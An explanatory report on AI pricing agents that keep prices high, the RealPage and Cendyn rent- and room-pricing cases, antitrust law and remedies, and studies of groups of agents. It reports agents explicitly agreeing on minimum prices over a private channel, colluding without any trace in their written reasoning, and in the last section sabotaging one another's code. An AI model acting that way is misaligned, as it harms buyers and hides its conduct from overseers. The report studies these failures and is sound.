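Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones made almost no difference, although in theory impatient sellers should collude less. The agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as they did with the ordinary undercutting prompt. The instruction gave no discount rate, so an agent could follow it and still give great weight to later profits.

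### Bidding below value

The researchers found a similar effect in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In the equilibrium of a single auction, both bid the full value and earn nothing. If both bid almost nothing and each won half the time, each would earn half the item's value on average.

The first prompt reminded the agents that lower bids mean lower payments, and the second that higher bids win more often. Over 12 runs with each prompt, each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value with the first and 0.6% with the second. One of the two agents always won, so although both reminders were true and sounded harmless, the auctioneer received on average about 77% of the item's value with the first prompt and 99% with the second.

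### Sellers with different goals or information

In most of these experiments, both sellers used the same model and the same prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ. They used the same market, and their agents ran on an open 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

They first extended the theory of repeated games to sellers that may not notice a price cut. Suppose both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma follow the harsh rule, but a defection goes unnoticed with probability 1 − *m*. A defector still gains 2 now, but it loses 2 in every later round only with probability *m*. Cooperation then holds if the discount factor *d* is at least

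1/(1 + *m*).

If rivals always notice, the threshold is the familiar 1/2. If they notice half the time, it rises to 2/3. Collusion should therefore be harder when one seller has little information about the other's prices or cares little about the future.

In the experiments, the prompt gave each agent a discount factor of 0.95 ("patient") or 0 ("impatient"). A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table shows the average over ten runs for each pair of sellers.

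| Sellers | Price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

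In the last two rows, prices never settled, and the figure is the lower of the two prices in the final round.

In a typical run with unequal information, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The better-informed seller tried to lead prices up, got no response and settled at 1.55. This was close to ordinary competition, since the most profitable single-round price against a rival at 1.60 is about 1.53. The remaining rise in price probably came more from the uninformed seller's caution than from any understanding between the two.

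Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly affected the price, but the sellers took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed.

Keppo and colleagues argue that a Q-learning program can't interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate, and suggest that regulators encourage sellers to use different kinds of algorithm. But their Q-learning programs had trained with other partners. Calvano and colleagues found that even two Q-learning programs mostly stop colluding at first when they meet new partners, so unfamiliarity may have mattered as much as the difference in algorithms.

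### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also report that additional sellers break up collusion, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. However, they compare all three with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price is lower and the monopoly price is higher, so the table uses the prices that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

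| Sellers | Observed price | Competitive price | Rise above it | Share of distance to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

With three sellers, the average price of 2.00 equaled the monopoly price, although the agents may have picked it because it is a round number. Prices fell as more sellers entered, but stayed above the competitive level even with five. The 1.51 figure for five sellers is the lowest price in the final round, so the average was higher, and their prices never settled. Adding sellers weakened collusion in this experiment, but less than the published percentages suggest.

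### Four companies' models in one market

Real sellers may also buy software built on different companies' models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a similar market and gave them cheap models from four families: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. He turned their reasoning off or down to the minimum. Each agent got a shorter version of the profit prompt and saw the last 20 rounds and its own notes, which were limited to 40 words each.

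With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives averages for the last 50 of 200 rounds. Lee ran each market 20 times and counted a run as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
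| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The all-GPT market has a negative profit gain mainly because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many buyers left. Someone who looked only at profits would wrongly conclude that the sellers were competing fiercely.

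Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect seemed to depend on which models were present. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude always at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then mostly held them, so a market with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher price. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices moving in nearly every run.

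In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price up but DeepSeek gained more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Charging six cents less gave DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. Across all the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, however, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

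Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and others sell more by charging slightly less. The pattern lasted because the leaders seldom retaliated. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini cut its price in the next round 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Yet a seller that drops to 1.50 while the other three charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

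Many of these high prices would therefore not count as collusion in the economists' sense. They seem to arise because the agents miss chances to undercut their rivals, so they may not last once an agent's owner notices.

### Do differences between sellers prevent collusion?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, while Lee finds no such general effect. Much of the disagreement comes from their choice of baseline. Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed pair with the most collusive pair, two patient sellers, whereas Lee compares a mixed market with the average of single-model markets, one for each model in the mix.

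By Lee's method, mixing patient and impatient sellers had almost no effect of its own on prices. Two patient sellers charged 1.80 and two impatient ones 1.47, which average 1.64, while the mixed pair charged 1.62. Replacing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered prices because the new seller had less reason to collude, and there is little sign that the difference in patience lowered them further. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither seller had the other's prices, so their results don't allow the same comparison for information.

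The two studies also vary different things. An instruction to ignore future profits removes the reason to collude, and hiding a rival's prices makes it hard to detect undercutting. Two models from different companies may start at different prices or react differently even when they have the same goal and see the same prices. They can still settle at high prices if both tend to stop changing them.

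Results from one model may not hold for another. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average price was 2.00 for a patient and an impatient seller, and 2.09 for sellers with unequal information. Both prices were lower, as the researchers expected, but still above the monopoly price. At 2.31, each seller earns about 0.24, only slightly more than under competition. If both charge 2.00, each earns 0.33, almost the monopoly profit. Replacing a patient seller with an impatient one may have made the market more profitable for both sellers.

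The same problem affects findings about the number of sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' study, four agents took 542 rounds to settle, but Lee's four Claude sellers settled within 15 rounds, at much higher prices. Since GPT-5 nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 all behaved differently, Lee's ranking applies to the four models he ranked, not to the companies that make them. In his main test, none of his mixed markets differed significantly from its baseline after he corrected for testing seven of them. The market with one seller of each model did differ significantly in a second test.

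### What the agent sees

Two sellers can also use the same model in different ways. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two such set-ups, mostly in a more competitive market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. In that market, most ordinary learning algorithms end up charging close to cost.

In the first set-up, the agent chose a price every round after reading the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. In the second, it saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds it gave a probability for each price on a list, and a computer used these probabilities to draw the prices for the following rounds. Buyers got 15% of the total gains from trade when both agents saw the full record and kept prices high, compared with 95% when both saw only summaries and ended near the competitive price.

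The researchers changed the features one at a time, in the logit market of the earlier studies, to find out which mattered. Agents that gave probabilities instead of a single price still charged about the monopoly price. But hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved the gap between the average price and the competitive price. With all the features of the second set-up together, the average price was 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so these effect sizes are rough estimates.

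This supports Keppo and colleagues' finding about information, but hiding prices doesn't guarantee competition. In the harsher market, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full record with one that saw summaries and set its probabilities every round. The highest price allowed was 0.36, and the competitive range ended at about 0.13. When both agents could see each other's prices, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 rounds. When the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices, the average was 0.26, about twice the top of the competitive range. That agent had learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

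The second agent also took most of the profit, 66% when prices were visible and 71% when they were not. It mostly matched or undercut a rival that kept returning to a high price, much as DeepSeek did with Gemini in Lee's markets. But each of these results comes from a single run, and in other pairings the leader sometimes collected more than the follower.

Sellers may want such agents even if no rival colludes. Against four ordinary learning algorithms, agents with summaries earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting with high prices. But a better opponent, an algorithm that calculated what every possible price would have earned, priced just below a language model's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model gave up its high price and the market price fell.

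### When sellers share one model

Two sellers that use the same model may coordinate before observing anything about each other. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, even though the models generate text partly at random. People who want to coordinate without talking have to guess which price the others will find obvious, whereas copies of one model can start with the same guess.

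Agents that guess the same price do not necessarily choose a profitable one. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of its competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Shared prompts can also make sellers more alike. Fish and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share ready-made versions of ChatGPT, some of which help with pricing. If one became popular, competing sellers could end up using the same instructions as well as the same model, without contacting each other.

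Training could create another link between competing sellers. A company that trained its model on the results of many clients might reward pricing advice that raised all their profits together. Competitors would then share an adviser trained on both their results. Fish and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by keeping the agents' exchanges out of the model's training data. The experiments above don't test this possibility, since their models stayed the same throughout each run.

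### Prompts and penalties against collusion

The simplest defence is to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini agents this instruction without explaining how to avoid collusion, and ran each pair of sellers five times. The price charged by two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. It fell from 2.00 to 1.05 when one seller was patient and the other impatient, and from 2.09 to 1.44 when the sellers had unequal information.

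The instruction clearly affected the agents, but two of these three prices are far below the competitive price of 1.47. At 1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit and could immediately earn more by raising its price. The agents may have confused this market with the textbook case of identical products, in which competition drives prices down to cost. GPT-5-mini made the same mistake without the instruction, charging 1.05 when both sellers were impatient. A seller is unlikely to want an agent that gives up nearly all its profit, and Keppo and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to check whether the agent's prompt contains the instruction.

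Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose study Lee summarises, tested ways to prevent collusion in a different market, where pairs of agents chose how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. In an earlier version of this market, agents had colluded by each giving up the product its rival made more cheaply. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 runs for each set of rules. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an outside system that enforced the rules did. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

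The type of market may explain why the prohibition worked in one study but not the other. An agent that sets a price can comply by cutting it, but an agent that gives up a product its rival makes more cheaply may classify this as sensible specialisation rather than market division, and so not apply the prohibition. An outside enforcer can act on what the firms produce, however the agents classify their conduct.

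Reading the agents' notes is not enough to rule out collusion. According to recent work on reasoning models that Bichler and colleagues cite, agents can collude without any sign of it in their prompts or written reasoning. In Lee's markets, GPT agents almost never wrote about collusion or cooperation, but their customers paid the highest prices.

Limiting what agents see is another option, but the mixed pairings show that it can fail. It would also be hard to impose on online shops, because rivals can read their prices from public pages. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole pricing system, including the model, its prompt, the information it receives and how often it sets prices, against several kinds of opponent. They also suggest that sellers keep records of all of these and of any manual price changes, because the same average price can come from steady high prices or from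 repeated rounds of raising and undercutting.

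## Rent-setting software and the law on algorithmic collusion

RealPage is the largest supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings in the United States. Landlords gave it private data about their leases, and its software used the data to recommend rents to them and to their competitors. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, and in January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants. RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement did not decide whether the arrangement was illegal.

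### How private leases became recommended rents

Two of RealPage's products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, used data from many landlords on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). Both products collected this data from the programs that landlords use to manage leases and track payments.

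AIRM uses three models trained on such data. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building. The other two predict how likely an existing tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and one after. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand at the building and recommends a rent for each group of similar flats. The landlord can accept or override the recommendation, or let the software accept it automatically.

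Signed leases can show discounts that advertisements leave out. A landlord that advertises a flat at $2,000 a month but gives the tenant one month free on a one-year lease charges an average of about $1,833 a month. Rivals that see only the advertisement don't know that this landlord has undercut them, and collusion is harder to sustain when price cuts go unnoticed. Software that reads the leases can account for the discount even if no landlord sees a rival's lease.

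The department also objected to rules that RealPage had built into the software. Under one rule, the software could recommend a rent above a price range based on competitors' data, but not below it. If the range was $1,800 to $2,200, it might recommend $2,250 to a landlord with few empty flats, but it would not recommend $1,750 to a landlord with many. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a group of flats reached its target occupancy.

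### What the Justice Department alleged

The department argued that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data, and that each landlord had agreed to align its pricing with its competitors' by adopting the software. It pointed out that RealPage and landlords had used a version of the saying "a rising tide raises all ships" to explain how the software affected rents, and that competing landlords had discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. In a separate claim, it accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that other suppliers could not compete without collecting similar data.

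The Justice Department does not think it needs evidence of a backroom deal or direct contact between competitors, according to the law firm Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) in its case against Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats, instead alleges that using the software was likely to align landlords' prices and that the landlords understood this.

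The case therefore differs from the pricing experiments, in which programs arrived at high prices by themselves. Here, people decided to supply the data and wrote the rules that favoured higher rents.

### Why high prices are not enough

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts interpret this to require an agreement, which they have described as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". If two petrol stations watch each other's signs and each decides on its own not to cut its price, they have not broken this law, even if drivers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

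European law covers somewhat more, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The UK has a similar rule. A concerted practice is coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, without necessarily reaching an agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice accepts that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do, so tacit collusion is generally legal under these rules. One reason is that no sensible seller ignores its rivals' prices, so a court would struggle to tell a seller how to behave instead.

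Cartels rarely leave a written agreement, so US courts accept indirect evidence. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, explains the test in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). Competitors that behave alike may each be acting independently, so a plaintiff must also point to "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be against a firm's interest if it acted alone, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

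A shared supplier complicates the test. Lawyers compare such a case to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The customers have contracts with the supplier, but a plaintiff must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the customers. If that agreement fixes prices, courts presume it is harmful. Most other agreements are illegal only if their harm to competition outweighs their benefits.

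### Two rulings on the same company's software

Defendants usually argue that each firm independently chose a good tool. Casino-hotels in Atlantic City told the Third Circuit that there is no problem with businesses separately choosing the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. This argument has some force, because two landlords that buy the same spreadsheet program have not agreed on rents, and a better forecast of demand is useful to a landlord even if no rival has one.

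The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted the defence in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Guests at Las Vegas hotels had sued over Cendyn's room-pricing software. The court held that competing hotels' independent purchases of licences for the software were not enough to support a claim. MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed* (2025) reports that the court found no causal link between the licences and a restraint on trade, either in the licences' terms or in how they operated.

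In July 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Guests alleged that Atlantic City hotels sent Cendyn private data on prices and occupancy, and that Cendyn's software processed each hotel's data along with its competitors'. They also alleged that the hotels charged the software's recommended rate 90% of the time.

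The guests argued that the hotels had changed their behaviour, too. Casino-hotels earn most of their money from gambling and used to offer cheap rooms to attract gamblers. A hotel that raised its rates alone would risk losing gamblers to its rivals, so it had more reason to raise them if it expected the others to follow.

The lower court dismissed the case because it thought the guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private data (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Third Circuit read the complaint differently. Pooling matters because a tool that runs on rivals' private data works only if the rivals contribute too. A firm that joins knowing this comes closer to an understanding with its rivals than one that buys software that doesn't use their data.

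The courts may disagree less than lawyers suggest when they call the two rulings a split. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide the kind of claim that succeeded in the Third. In the Atlantic City case, the Third Circuit decided only that the guests' allegations could support a finding of price-fixing if the guests can prove them.

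The Third Circuit recognised that the economic evidence is mixed. It cited a 2019 study by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, which found that better forecasts can make firms more tempted to undercut one another when customers are willing to pay high prices.

### The RealPage settlement

The settlement is a consent judgment, an order that both sides agree on and a judge approves. The table compares the practices the Justice Department described with the terms in its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

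| | Before | Under the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Data for recommending a rent | Includes competitors' private data | The landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training the models | Includes competitors' private data | Competitors' private data only if at least 12 months old and not from leases still in effect |
| Price range | Recommendations can go above the top but not below the bottom | Landlords can let recommendations go as far below the bottom as above the top |
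| Automatic acceptance | The software can accept its own recommendations | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| User meetings | Landlords discuss pricing strategies | RealPage may not host such discussions |

One exception lets RealPage use another owner's data for a new building if the building's owner has no comparable data of its own, until the building has two years of records. The data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use it for two competing owners in the same area.

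The judgment also bars RealPage's three current models from distinguishing between areas smaller than a state. Any new model trained on competitors' private data may not distinguish between places within the country at all. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. It must pay for a monitor for three years and let the department inspect its code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

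The judgment stops RealPage from using competitors' current private data in the ways at the centre of the case. But competing landlords can still get recommendations from the same models, trained partly on one another's old leases, and the software can still react to the rents that rivals advertise. Critics called the settlement too weak, but one critic's claim that it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy", reported in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'*, goes too far given the limits on current private data.

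The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge bars the company from using outside software trained on other landlords' private data, however old. But it also lets the company use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment, which allows such training.

### Where the cases stand

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. This may not have been the last step, because MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. The distinction matters less in practice because RealPage had agreed to follow the terms while it waited for the court.

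State enforcers were still pursuing claims against RealPage after the settlement, and the court had refused to dismiss them, Perlman (2026) reported on 1 October 2026 in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*. Five of the six property managers have settled with the department, most recently Pinnacle in September 2026. Camden Property Trust had not settled by then, according to Multifamily Dive.

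Renters brought their own lawsuits in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026 a judge approved settlements under which 41 property companies, including Camden, will pay about $360 million. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the case as settled, but Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the settlements don't cover RealPage and that the case against it continues. The property companies deny wrongdoing, and a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the payments are weak evidence that the software raised rents.

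### Where liability is clear and where it is not

Liability is clearest when people form a cartel and use software to run it. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Using a program to change the prices makes no difference to liability, and the CMA's March 2026 statement, *AI and collusion*, calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal".

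When rivals use the same supplier, liability depends on what they share and what they know. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if it never sees that information. The supplier may be liable too. Knowledge also mattered in the 2016 EU case *Eturas*, in which the operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves from it.

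The US Justice Department has threatened criminal charges in some of these cases. *Collusion By Code* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Daniel Glad, the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said algorithmic conduct is not beyond the reach of criminal law. He was referring to competitors that use the same tool on the understanding that it will use their private data to set one another's prices. The department had already argued in 2023 that such an arrangement can count as price-fixing even if the software only recommends prices. So far, its cases over shared tools such as RealPage's have all been civil.

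Liability is least clear when each firm uses its own agent and the agents learn to keep prices high. O'Brien advises companies that autonomous pricing agents will not protect them from criminal liability. But an agent's owner would still have to be party to an agreement, and Glad's description requires an understanding between competitors. Two shops have no such understanding if their agents simply track each other's prices. An owner who notices the pattern and leaves the agent running is knowingly profiting from a rival's predictable behaviour, but that is not an agreement either.

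Two sellers that separately subscribe to the same language model fall somewhere in between. They share a supplier, and copies of one model may set the same price without any contact. But unless the supplier pools the sellers' private data, they resemble the Las Vegas hotels, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably protect them.

### State and city laws

Some US states have tried to make these cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. The term covers any method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private. The law also lets a plaintiff begin a case without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes a lawsuit like the one in Las Vegas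 easier to start in California's courts. The plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy or coercion.

New York's law applies only to housing and goes further. It took effect in December 2025 and covers software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can be liable even if it has never spoken to another landlord. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech because it restricts advice based on public as well as private information.

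Crowell reports that New Jersey passed two laws in 2026, one on rent-setting algorithms and one on surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a customer's price. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis are among the cities that ban certain rent-setting software. The rent-setting rules target software that serves several landlords, so they generally don't cover landlords that each develop their own.

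### Remedies for agents that nobody told to collude

The RealPage judgment relies mainly on limits on data, which suit a case in which rivals gave private data to the same supplier. Such limits would do little about independent agents, which reached high prices in the pricing experiments using only their own results and their rivals' past prices. A law could ban software from reading public prices, but that would also stop sellers from noticing and matching a rival's discount.

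Audits could find such agents. The RealPage judgment lets the department inspect the company's code, but a language model's code shows little about how it will set prices. The CMA accepts that a traditional audit may not be enough and suggests also testing how an agent responds to differently worded prompts. An auditor that tests an agent in a simulated market would still need a standard for judging the result, since prices can be high without any threats. And if the law prohibits only agreements, a firm may not have broken the law even if its agent fails the test.

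Rules on prompts would be easy to adopt. The CMA suggests that businesses explicitly instruct language models not to collude when using them to set prices. A rule requiring this would apply to agents that nobody told to collude. But tests of these instructions have had mixed results, and a prompt can raise prices without mentioning collusion. A regulator would therefore learn more by testing how a prompt affects prices than by searching it for suspicious words.

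If businesses were liable for the agents they deploy, they would have a reason to run these tests themselves. US law already lets victims of a cartel recover three times their losses. A cartel that overcharges its customers by $1 million could therefore owe $3 million, so it can expect to lose money if its chance of having to pay is above one third. For independent agents that chance is close to zero because there is no agreement to prove, and neither a larger overcharge nor higher damages would change this.

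A legislature could instead make businesses liable for the prices their AI agents reach. That would cover agents that nobody told to collude, but a court would have to estimate the competitive price, and an honest seller could not be sure in advance that it was obeying the law. A narrower rule could apply only to a business that knew its agent was keeping prices high and did nothing, but this might encourage businesses not to check what their agents are doing.

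In a market investigation, the UK's CMA may be able to remedy harm from coordination without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding, tacit or explicit. It could therefore act against independent agents that had learned to keep prices high. It would still have to show that competition was not working properly, and it could order changes to the market but not fine firms for past prices.

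## Groups of AI agents in shared markets and codebases

Competition law applies most clearly when rivals talk to each other and agree on prices. AI agents may do this if they can communicate. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, between three and eight Claude agents with the same wholesale cost competed in a pricing game, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent told the others that a price war would hurt everybody's margins and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

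The researchers then removed every direct communication channel. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an agreed minimum, because fierce competition can also lead sellers with equal costs to charge the same price. Competition would push that price close to cost, but Anthropic does not report the markup over wholesale cost, which is needed to tell the two apart. Collusion is still plausible, because language models in the academic pricing experiments kept prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

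### Copies of one model act alike

Anthropic also found that its agents behaved much more alike than a group of people would. Agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the information they have. If all three are similar, the agents usually make similar choices, even when they have many options.

In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a program at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and give it any name. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked another group to build something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. These agents could have discussed their projects with each other, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

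This similarity makes tacit collusion easier. Suppose three sellers each choose one of ten reasonable prices. If they choose independently and at random, all three choose the same price 1% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of choosing the same favourite, as with the branch name, all three choose it 22% of the time. Copies are also likely to respond to a price cut in the same way, so an agent can predict a rival copy's response by considering what it would do itself. Q-learning programs, by contrast, had to learn about each new partner by trial and error.

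Similarity between agents also makes a sudden collapse more likely. Suppose 30 agents share a computer system that fails if at least half of them overload it, and each agent has a 10% chance of doing so. On average, three agents will overload the system, whether or not they act alike. But the chance that 15 or more do so is less than one in ten million if they decide independently, and 10% if they always make the same decision. A developer who tested one agent at a time would measure 10% in both cases and could not tell which kind of group it had.

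Anthropic saw a collapse of this kind when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. An agent may get ahead by asking more often than the others, but when all of them do, the requests clog the system.

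Agents that act alike don't always cooperate, though similarity can in theory support cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy. They then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their scores. An agent that expected its copies to defect whenever it did would have had a reason to keep cooperating. These agents either didn't expect this or didn't act on it.

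Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different developers. It suggests a central forum could help agents agree on rules for sharing a resource. In a market, however, the same forum would give sellers a place to agree on prices. Anderson concludes that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. Otherwise, whatever makes the agents misbehave may affect the monitor too.

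### Working on the same code

Groups of agents work well when the agents don't depend on one another. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, discuss their work on a forum and review each other's findings. The group, which ran on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the units of text a model produces. Agents that worked separately, each on its own part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the group found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the code that both searched, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a developer would find more by using both.

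Writing a program together was harder. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still completed most of their changes. All the games were bad. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

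Groups also often failed to combine what their members knew. In another test, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts that only individual agents knew should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than chance. Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose members often keep quiet about what only they know or stop pressing it once the others agree.

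### Three agents with conflicting instructions

The agents in those tasks shared a goal. To study conflict, Anthropic recreated a problem it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of one model four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. The conflict started because the users' instructions were incompatible, not because anyone was hostile, but once one agent retaliated, the others had real evidence of an attack.

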